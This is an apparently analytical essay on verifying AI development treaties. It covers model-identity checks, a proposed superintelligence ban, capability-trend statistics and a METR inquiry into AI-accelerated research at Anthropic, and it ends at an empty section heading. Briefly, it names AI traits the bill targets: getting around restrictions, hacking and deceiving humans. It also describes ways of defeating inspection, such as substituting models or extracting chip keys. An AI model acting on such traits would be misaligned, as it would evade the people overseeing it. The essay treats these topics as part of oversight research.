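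Even whole-lab inspection sometimes uses products as evidence. AI Frontiers proposes limits on post-training, which inspectors would enforce by measuring how much more capable and efficient a model becomes. A capability gain is much better evidence for these inspectors than for an outsider, because they can run the same tests on the model before and after post-training, and they know what data went into the training. With access to the records, they can rule out most of the innocent explanations for a gain.

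### Is the tested model the one in use?

A test proves little if a developer can give inspectors a weaker model than the one it uses. Inspectors can't rely on the model's name to rule this out, because, as *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out, a company may host a modified, distilled or substituted version under a familiar name.

One solution uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so an inspector can recognise a model by its hash without seeing the weights. The inspector must also know that the hash belongs to the model that is running. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that is designed to resist tampering even by its owner, can supply that link. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out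 a procedure for AI systems that assess grant applications, and it would suit a treaty too:

1. Before the evaluation, the processor calculates hashes of the weights, the software that runs them, the instructions to the model and the security settings.
2. The processor signs the result with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. It adds the time and a one-off number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
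3. An independent verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list published in advance.

If the processors that serve the model to users produce the same hashes, the tested model is the one in use. The settings have to match as well as the weights, since changing just two settings raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) recommends that each report cover the sampling settings (which control how the model picks its words) and any rules that steer or filter its answers.

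This might not stop a determined government. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart warned that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. AI Frontiers mentions attacks that physically extract a chip's keys or use a laser to flip bits in it.

Other methods depend less on the security of the chip. A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model's weights. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a system called zkLLM can do this for models with up to 13 billion weights, in under 15 minutes per proof. Frontier models have hundreds of billions or trillions. If each proof took 15 minutes, proving the answers to a 1,000-question test would take 250 hours, even for a small model.

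Spot checks are more practical. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme in which the company records the intermediate results of the model's calculations and their hashes. A verifier then repeats a few blocks of the calculation in a trusted execution environment and looks for mismatches. Like zkLLM, the scheme needs the company's cooperation.

An inspector without that cooperation can compare a service's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. *From Models to Services* describes a statistical test of this kind that used about ten answers per prompt and had a median power (the chance of catching a typical alteration) of 77.4%. *CertClaim* (2026), a paper on coding agents, found that existing audits either flagged honest companies after authorised changes or missed models derived from the one the company claimed to run. Its solution is to define all the authorised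 versions in advance and check whether any of them could explain the evidence. A treaty would need a similar list so that routine updates don't keep triggering false alarms.

Even a perfect match would not show how the developer made the model. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that two training runs with the same procedure on the same hardware produce different weights, because tiny rounding differences build up over millions of steps. An inspector who repeats the declared training therefore cannot expect to get the same hash.

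A match also doesn't rule out a better model running on other machines. To rule that out, inspectors would need reports from every chip that could run such a model. Scher's catalogue includes a check like this, which would let chips run only approved models. But the closest precedent is copy protection on films and software, which has a poor track record.

### A US bill that bans what a model can do

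A rule can also target the product directly, so nobody has to prove how the developer made it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) writes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

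The bill would also outlaw any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary, notes that the bill lists six. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

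Under this rule, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for internal use. As with any capability cap, the model's history would not matter. A lab would break the law if its model could automate its research, even if people did all of that research. A lab whose agents were too weak to automate its research or speed it up much would not violate this clause.

It is hard to decide when a model has crossed the line. The sponsors have said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI, and Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that leading labs are developing now. "Greatly accelerate" is even harder to test, because the size of the speed-up depends on a lab's staff, software and chips as well as on the model. METR had to examine a company in its 2026 inquiry into whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because no test of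 a checkpoint alone could have answered the question. The ban on superintelligence itself has a similar problem. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, says the ban would extend to systems that someone could easily modify to reach the forbidden level, so inspectors would have to test modified versions too.

In November Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. If that bill banned the process rather than the ability to carry it out, inspectors would again need evidence of what a lab's agents had done.

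Logs could matter even under the original bill. A log of an agent finishing research tasks on its own is direct evidence that it can do them, even if a test missed that ability. OpenAI's report that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided would be useful to a prosecutor. A court would still have to decide whether completing that share of tasks counts as automating research.

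## Two capability jumps: reasoning models in 2024 and Claude Mythos in 2026

An inspector who judged developers only by test scores would have had two strong reasons for suspicion. Progress on the ECI sped up in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the company's own trend. The 2024 speed-up came before AI agents could do much research, and the cause of the Mythos jump is still disputed.

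### How reasoning models changed the trend

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers make such models by training an ordinary language model with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions or coding tasks. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the written reasoning behind correct attempts more likely and the reasoning behind wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to write worked solutions, so a developer can keep training for as long as it has suitable problems and enough chips.

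This can add a lot of capability for little extra training. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training an existing model, DeepSeek-V3. By the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the extra training took about 18% as much computation as training V3. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scores 139.7. The 6.6-point gain is about what the best non-reasoning models had been gaining in a year.

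To measure how the trend changed, Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record. It fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, trying 5,000 dates for the bend where the lines meet. The best fit put the bend in April 2024, with progress of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it. When Epoch AI repeated the calculation on resampled data, the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The evidence for a bend over a single straight line was moderate, with a Bayes factor of 5.7. This makes a bend about 85% likely if the two were considered equally likely beforehand.

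AI agents can't have contributed much to the 2024 jump, because the models available then could usually complete only short tasks. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4 Turbo's was under 7 minutes in April 2024, and o1-preview's was 22 minutes that September. If automated research had been banned at the time, an alarm triggered by jumps in capability would have gone off even though every lab was very probably complying.

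### Testing the speed-up on later data

A bent line always fits past scores at least as well as a straight one, because it has more freedom to follow them. Epoch AI's April 2026 study therefore fitted curves to early data and tested how well they predicted later data. It used four measures of progress:

- the ECI
- METR's time horizons, on a logarithmic scale
- an index that combines several maths benchmarks
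- an index of results on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning coding tasks.

Epoch AI compared eight curves for each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Another was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models, each with its own level and slope.

With the ECI, Epoch AI fitted every curve to scores up to June 2024 and measured each curve's errors over the following six months. It then added the next data point, fitted the curves again and repeated the test until the data ran out. It ranked the curves by average error. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, partly because frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

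Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best. They showed a sudden jump when reasoning models arrived and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. Some steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the study could not determine a single growth rate.

WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its results best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on these conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

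The three positive results are less independent than they look, because they all depend heavily on maths and programming. Reinforcement learning works best in those subjects, where a program can check answers. An authority that had relied on WeirdML to detect capability jumps would have seen nothing unusual in 2024.

### Steps, slopes and months of progress

A capability jump can be a one-time gain that leaves the pace of progress unchanged, or it can be a lasting increase in the pace, which adds more to the total every year. Reasoning models seem to have brought both. On Epoch AI's trend lines, they started about 4.7 points above other models in September 2024 and then gained 14 points a year instead of 6. After two years, the faster pace had added about 16 points, compared with 4.7 from the initial step.

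The step also helps explain why Epoch AI's earlier analysis dated the bend to April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out. Two connected lines can't represent a sudden jump, so the second line has to start climbing early. Extended backwards, the trend for reasoning models meets the trend for other models in about February 2024. The early date is therefore weak evidence that something other than reasoning models started the acceleration.

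Points on the index are easier to interpret as months of progress:

months = 12 × points ÷ points per year

At 14 points a year, a 5-point lead equals about four months of progress (12 × 5 ÷ 14). At the older pace of 6 points a year, the same lead would have equaled ten months. These conversions are imprecise because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model in its September data, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is more than five months of progress at 14 points a year.

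Just after a jump, there may be only one unusually high score. Either a one-time step or a steeper trend could explain it, and the two explanations differ only in the scores they predict for later models.

### Why estimates for Mythos Preview range from 1.86 to 4.28

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the model's system card, a report on its capabilities and risks, Anthropic introduced a test for acceleration based on the AECI, its own version of the ECI. The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. For the test, Anthropic kept only its own models that had set a company record, chose one as a breakpoint, and fitted one line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones. The "slope ratio" is the later slope divided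 by the earlier slope, so it is 1 if the slope has not changed.

Anthropic tried each of the three preceding models as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog article about the jump, lists the slopes behind the two extremes:

| Breakpoint | Earlier pace (points a year) | Later pace (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
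| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier paces are almost identical, so nearly all of the disagreement is about what came later. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so a line starting there depends on two models. The blog article reads their scores off Anthropic's chart as roughly 153 and 161. A gain of 8 points in two months is a pace of 48 points a year. A pace of 67.4 implies a gain of about 11 points, so the reading may be off, as the article concedes. If measurement error had exaggerated the 8-point gain by 3 points, the true pace would be 30. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the pace would have been 32. Starting from Opus 4.5 spreads the gain over four and a half months, so measurement error and release timing matter less.

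The score for Mythos Preview was very uncertain. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks had become too easy for it, and a test that a model nearly always passes reveals little about how far the model's ability exceeds the test's difficulty. Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and got wide error bars for Mythos Preview. It was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, since a different but reasonable selection could make the jump look larger or smaller.

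Forecasts depend heavily on whether a jump is a one-time gain or a lasting increase in the pace of progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculates that if the faster pace lasted, with agents' time horizons doubling every month, agents would be completing tasks that take a human expert more than five years by the end of 2026. The article says it is more likely that Mythos Preview was an outlier.

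### The cause Anthropic gave

Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards, but said the measurement "does not, on its own, tell us why". It attributed the gains it could identify to human research. METR later examined this explanation in its own inquiry, and others disputed it. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, who said AI models had not significantly helped them with the advances. It gave outside reviewers extra detail but would not publish it because the research was sensitive. Anthropic described this as its most direct evidence and the hardest to substantiate in public.

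The system card gives another reason to doubt that AI had doubled the pace of progress, which Anthropic treats as a warning threshold. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. But research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, and Anthropic calculated that the overall pace would less than double. Doubling the pace through staff productivity would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

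In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cites a lower estimate from Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research, who thinks the true productivity gain was about 1.6-fold. Todd reckons a gain of that size would speed up progress by about 20%. He thinks a fluke, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large training run is more likely than help from AI to explain the jump. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model, which suggests it was about five times as large.

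Mythos Preview could not have caused the whole jump, because most of the research that produces a model happens before the model exists. If AI did speed up that research, earlier models are the likely cause. An inspector investigating a jump therefore needs records from the months before it, which the developer may not have kept unless an agreement required it.

Anthropic's follow-up shows why such records are useful. In the first weeks of internal use, employees credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. When Anthropic checked, the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had carried out an approach a person had specified. In others, the full timeline made it unclear who deserved the credit. Because Anthropic has an interest in the answer, a treaty inspector should want to see the timelines too.

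### Why Epoch AI's index showed no recent speed-up

IFP, an American think tank, notes that Anthropic's index suggested a new, faster trend in AI capabilities, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. An outside authority that relied on Epoch AI would therefore have reached a different conclusion from one that relied on Anthropic. Both indexes could be right, because Anthropic's follows the company's own best models and Epoch AI's follows the best from any developer.

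Epoch AI's data show Anthropic catching up. Opus 4.5 was about 4 points below the trend in November 2025, and Fable 5 was half a point above it in June 2026. Anthropic's best publicly available models improved by about 23 points a year over that period, while the trend rose by 14. A company can accelerate sharply while the world's best model stays on trend.

The two indices also use different tests. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's has more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on maths at the top end. If so, Anthropic's more closely measures the abilities that matter for automated research. But outsiders can't check an index made mostly of private benchmarks, and a developer under investigation would have a strong incentive to choose tests that made its progress look ordinary.

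Mythos Preview is missing from Epoch AI's September data. Todd cites an outside attempt to convert its AECI score to the public scale. The result was about 161, which is probably a little too high. The trend for that week was 159.6, so even the uncorrected figure was only about a month ahead of the trend.

### The record up to November 2026

The next few Anthropic models did little to show whether Mythos Preview was a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend. Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement, landed close to the old AECI trend. That doesn't show the jump was a one-off, because Opus 4.7 was a cheaper model in a different product line and did not beat Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8, released in May, didn't beat it either, according to Anthropic (2026), so neither model shows how fast the company's best models are improving.

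Progress on Epoch AI's index seemed slow that summer. In the 1 September data, no model had beaten Fable 5's June score of 162.5, although the trend had reached about 165 by then. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had both scored 166, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored higher.

Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on the Fable version. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record ECI score of 174. The trend before GPT-6 Astra gives 168 for the same week, so Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of it. But the top of Epoch AI's 90% prediction range for the next record was almost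 exactly 174, so whether an alarm set there went off could have depended on how Epoch AI rounded the score.

A record score does not show that a model can do a researcher's job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index.

Fable 5.2 also provides a better test of whether Mythos Preview was a one-off step. It scored 179.4 on the AECI (Lifland, 2026, *Seth Lifland's Shortform*). From about 161 in April, the index would have reached only 170 by 9 November at Anthropic's old pace, 178 at the lower of the two faster paces (28.8 points a year), and 201 at the higher one. The result fits a lasting rise to roughly twice the old pace much better than it fits a single step or a fourfold acceleration. This check is rough because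 the starting score was read from a chart and Anthropic may have changed the scale as it added benchmarks.

An authority could have had three alarms in a little over two years: the 2024 break, Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index and Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's. The number would depend on the trend it used as a baseline. Lifland also mentions an unreleased Anthropic model with an AECI score of 186.3. Anthropic's pace before Mythos Preview would have taken the index to only about 166 by early December, but one reader replied that 186.3 was on trend, judging by the gains between recent Opus models. An authority that kept updating its baseline with the latest models would soon treat a much faster pace as normal.

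## METR's 2026 inquiry into whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research

Anthropic's explanation of the Mythos Preview jump relied on unpublished interviews. From August to October 2026, METR examined the company's progress from the inside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest attempt so far to infer from how good a company's models are how it made them. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Test scores moderately support the conclusion about speed, but the conclusion about AI's role depends on internal records that outsiders mostly cannot see.

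### What METR could examine

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

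The data covered much more than test scores. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it covered, which includes measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also did not ask to run the unreleased models. METR therefore had to take Anthropic's word for their scores, which a treaty inspector should not have to do.

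The inquiry also depended on Anthropic's continued cooperation. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety work, and METR never reached a conclusion on that question.

### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

METR's findings matter for a rule that Anthropic set for itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also consider it met if there were a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

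- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the baseline rate. It has to be double both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it sustained, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed much to research.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, compute or general productivity. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

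Doubling the rate means fitting two ordinary years of progress into one. In the policy's example, training compute and efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

The policy requires much less evidence about the cause than about the speed, because automation only has to be a plausible cause. That makes sense for a company deciding when to take precautions. A verification authority accusing a developer of breaking a ban on automated research would need stronger evidence about the cause.

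In July 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold to also exclude cases where AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress are declining, so the overall rate stays the same. Anthropic would not count this as dramatic acceleration, because the trend might continue. A ban on automated research would still prohibit it, but an inspector looking for jumps in capability would see only a steady trend while AI did most of the research.

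### How fast the scores rose

METR compared growth in Anthropic's AECI scores since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a commentary that replots METR's data, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

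The interval leaves out a lot of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR made other reasonable analytic choices, such as assuming a different distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so scores are least certain for the newest models, and those scores determine the later slope.

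The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the combined data could understate how much Anthropic sped up.

These figures cannot establish whether Anthropic doubled its pace. The estimate of 1.9 is just below the policy's threshold, with an interval that extends well to either side, and 1.4 is far below it. The baseline may also be too low, because the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate, and METR warned that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the fastest sustained rate was 18 points a year instead of 15, for example, a pace of 29 would be an acceleration of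 only 1.6.

METR also considered evidence it could not publish in reaching its overall judgement of "around twice". Most of the team agreed with this judgement, and METR said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and someone can grade the result. How much of the gain carries over to open-ended work is uncertain.

### Why unreleased models changed the picture

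Scores from newer, unreleased models made it much less plausible that Mythos Preview was a one-time step and that progress had otherwise continued at the old rate. With those scores included, the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. The released models alone left room for the one-time-step reading, which Mowshowitz calls valid, though he was always sceptical of it. An inspector needs later models to tell a one-time step from a lasting acceleration, and the latest ones may exist only inside the company.

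Anthropic had already disclosed one such model in August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company had a model called Model 2, which was more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and which it planned to use only internally. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 scored just 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the AECI, less than a month of progress at the recent rate.

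Model 2 did much better on a test closer to AI research. Anthropic's CoBench tests whether models can find the root causes of technical problems that the company's staff have already solved. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of them, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic had not trained Model 2 in a broad range of general skills, since the model was meant for internal work. An authority that tracked only a general index could therefore overlook the model most useful for automating research.

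METR also needed records to plot these models on a graph. A model that was never released has no launch date, so METR used the date when most Anthropic employees gained access. That date also matters when working out what caused an improvement, because a model cannot speed up staff who do not have it yet.

The extra models may not all represent separate advances. dprkay points out that Model 2 and another unreleased model, "Model 3 Early", each have the same date as a public model and a score within 1.7 points of it. dprkay infers that each pair came from the same pre-trained model. If so, METR had fewer independent signs of acceleration than points on its graph.

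### A step at Mythos and a smaller change of slope

The unreleased models are evidence against a step alone, but they don't rule out a step combined with a smaller acceleration. dprkay found that this combination fitted METR's data quite well, with progress after Mythos Preview at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

Research that used Mythos Preview would take time to show up in later models, since people have to learn to use the new model and then train its successors. dprkay therefore also tried starting the faster trend ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, which gave an acceleration of 1.69. With either start date, part of the year's gain came from the one-time step, which adds nothing to next year's progress, so the forecast is lower than METR's main estimate would suggest.

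Mythos Preview was probably much larger than Anthropic's earlier models, and a bigger training run could have produced the step without help from AI. METR says it is confident the acceleration did not come from training compute growing faster than before. dprkay was unsure whether this covers the step at Mythos Preview or only the steeper slope. Anthropic's compute records could settle whether a bigger training run caused the step, but dprkay had only the scores.

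Separating the trends by type of model doesn't resolve it either. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the smaller Opus models were improving at 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. If both trends continued, the Opus models would soon overtake the larger ones. Anthropic may have distilled Mythos into its Opus models, which would help them catch up without any change in the pace of research. dprkay thinks distillation can only be part of the explanation, because Opus 5.5 was already close to the Mythos trend.

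dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic was moving about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old pace. That would be more worrying than a constant doubling, since it would mean the acceleration was still growing. The errors in the scores are large enough, though, that dprkay also considers it possible that the apparent changes of slope are noise.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

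METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It called this subjective estimate substantially uncertain, and could not have derived it from the AECI scores alone. METR thought other factors had probably played a larger role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff disagreed on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third, "Researcher L", favoured an explanation that appears in the published report only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Readers can't easily judge METR's 80% without knowing what that factor was or why METR gave it less weight.

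Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. But AI can write most of the code without causing most of the progress. AI was mostly helping people do research, and METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without them, although researchers described "signs of life".

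Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say that material was missing and whether its conclusions depended on that material.

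Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. It also disclosed that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Inspectors with a legal right of access would not face that risk, and they could report to the treaty's members in confidence.

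Access to the redacted evidence would not remove all doubt, however. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. Scher argued that a capability gain can only prompt further investigation. METR's investigation was unusually thorough and had Anthropic's cooperation, but its conclusion about the cause was still a guess.

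### Did reasoning training arrive late at Anthropic?

Epoch AI's index had already shown progress almost doubling in 2024, when agents could do very little research. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same one, occurring later.

The argument starts from the trend in each company's own best models. OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and then led the field, so OpenAI's trend became nearly the same as the industry's. Anthropic's models did not speed up then. Their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible even in Epoch AI's public scores, and Anthropic then took the lead.

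Each company's pace of improvement doubled once. If reasoning training had doubled the industry's pace in 2024 and AI agents had doubled it again in 2025, the best models should now be improving at four times the original rate, but they aren't. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's doubling would have a different cause from OpenAI's. Perhaps Anthropic started using large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later.

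This is a serious objection because OpenAI's agents were also doing a lot of research by the summer of 2026. If agents alone could double a company's pace, OpenAI's trend should have steepened a second time. But OpenAI's agents may have been less useful, or their effects may not yet have reached its released models. Including Anthropic's unreleased models changed the estimate of its acceleration, and outsiders don't have the equivalent scores for OpenAI.

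METR's findings are partly compatible with the objection. METR also thought that factors other than AI had mattered in late 2025, and a new kind of training could have been one of them. The disagreement is mainly about why progress was still fast a year later. METR attributed most of that speed to AI, but reasoning training could also explain it, because adopting it seems to have sped up OpenAI's progress lastingly rather than producing a one-time jump.

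Even if training compute didn't grow any faster, something other than AI's help could explain the pace of Anthropic's progress. Reasoning training can produce large gains from a modest amount of extra computation, as DeepSeek's R1 did. A company could also move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. Anthropic's training records would show when it made any such shift and how much its models improved as a result. METR saw data on reinforcement learning and the compute devoted to it, so it was much better placed than nostalgebraist to judge. But Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the current pace to AI, so readers can't tell how well METR's evidence answers this objection.

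Future models may help separate the two explanations. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning already takes so much of training compute that its share may be impossible to double again. If the acceleration came from shifting compute to reasoning training, it should fade as the shift ends. If it came from AI doing research, it should continue or grow as the models improve, unless something else becomes a bottleneck. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.

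### From doubled progress to a faster researcher

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the inquiry or see the redacted evidence. Cotra concluded that AI would have to speed up researchers far more than twofold to double overall progress.

Part of the reason is that better methods have to supply all of the extra progress if training compute keeps growing at its old rate. In the scaling policy's example, efficiency would have to grow 27-fold in a year instead of threefold. That is three ordinary years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3), so research would have to produce improvements three times as fast. Cotra allows for two to three times.

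Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and the calculation assumes that AI has not given them any more of it. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics for combining inputs, and gives labour and experiment compute equal weight:

rate of improvement in methods = constant × labour^½ × experiment compute^½

If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling the rate of improvement requires four times the labour, because the square root of 4 is 2, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Cotra's estimate of a four-to-ninefold speedup comes from these two figures.

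Small changes in the inputs change the result a lot. The table applies the same method to METR's various estimates, using the policy's example of equal contributions from compute and efficiency and assuming that AI caused all of the acceleration. In the last column, labour has half the weight of experiment compute (exponents of ⅓ and ⅔).

| Overall acceleration | Required acceleration in methods | Labour speedup, equal weights | Labour speedup, labour weighted half as much |
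|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest estimate) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.8 | 7.8 | 22 |
| 2.0 (policy threshold) | 3.0 | 9.0 | 27 |
| 2.9 (highest estimate) | 4.8 | 23 | 111 |

METR's 80% estimate lowers the required labour speedup. If AI supplied 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised progress to about 1.7 times the old rate. With equal weights, that requires a labour speedup of about six.

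Cotra then raises the estimate from four-to-ninefold to about tenfold, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. At the old pace, growth in staff and compute was enough to compensate. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, but the human workforce keeps growing at about the same rate, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the faster pace. By October it had been doing so for several months. Cotra stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

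Cotra compares a tenfold speedup in this sense to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. They think, read and write ten times as fast, but their experiments still run at their usual speed. This is more of a speedup than giving each researcher nine assistants, who would get in each other's way and have to wait for one another.

In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the estimate of ten. The poll is weak confirmation, because staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. Anthropic itself had estimated a higher requirement in April, when it calculated that doubling progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported. Cotra's formula gives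 nearly the same result if research methods must improve three times as fast and labour has a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5. On those assumptions, a 12-fold speedup would not be enough to double progress.

The calculation assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so it cannot show that it did. If nostalgebraist is right that a new kind of training caused most of the acceleration, researchers did not need to become ten times as fast. But the calculation does give inspectors something to check in a company's records. A tenfold speedup should shorten the time researchers take to get from an idea to a tested result, and if that time had barely changed, the AI explanation would be hard to defend.

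### METR's review of the August risk report

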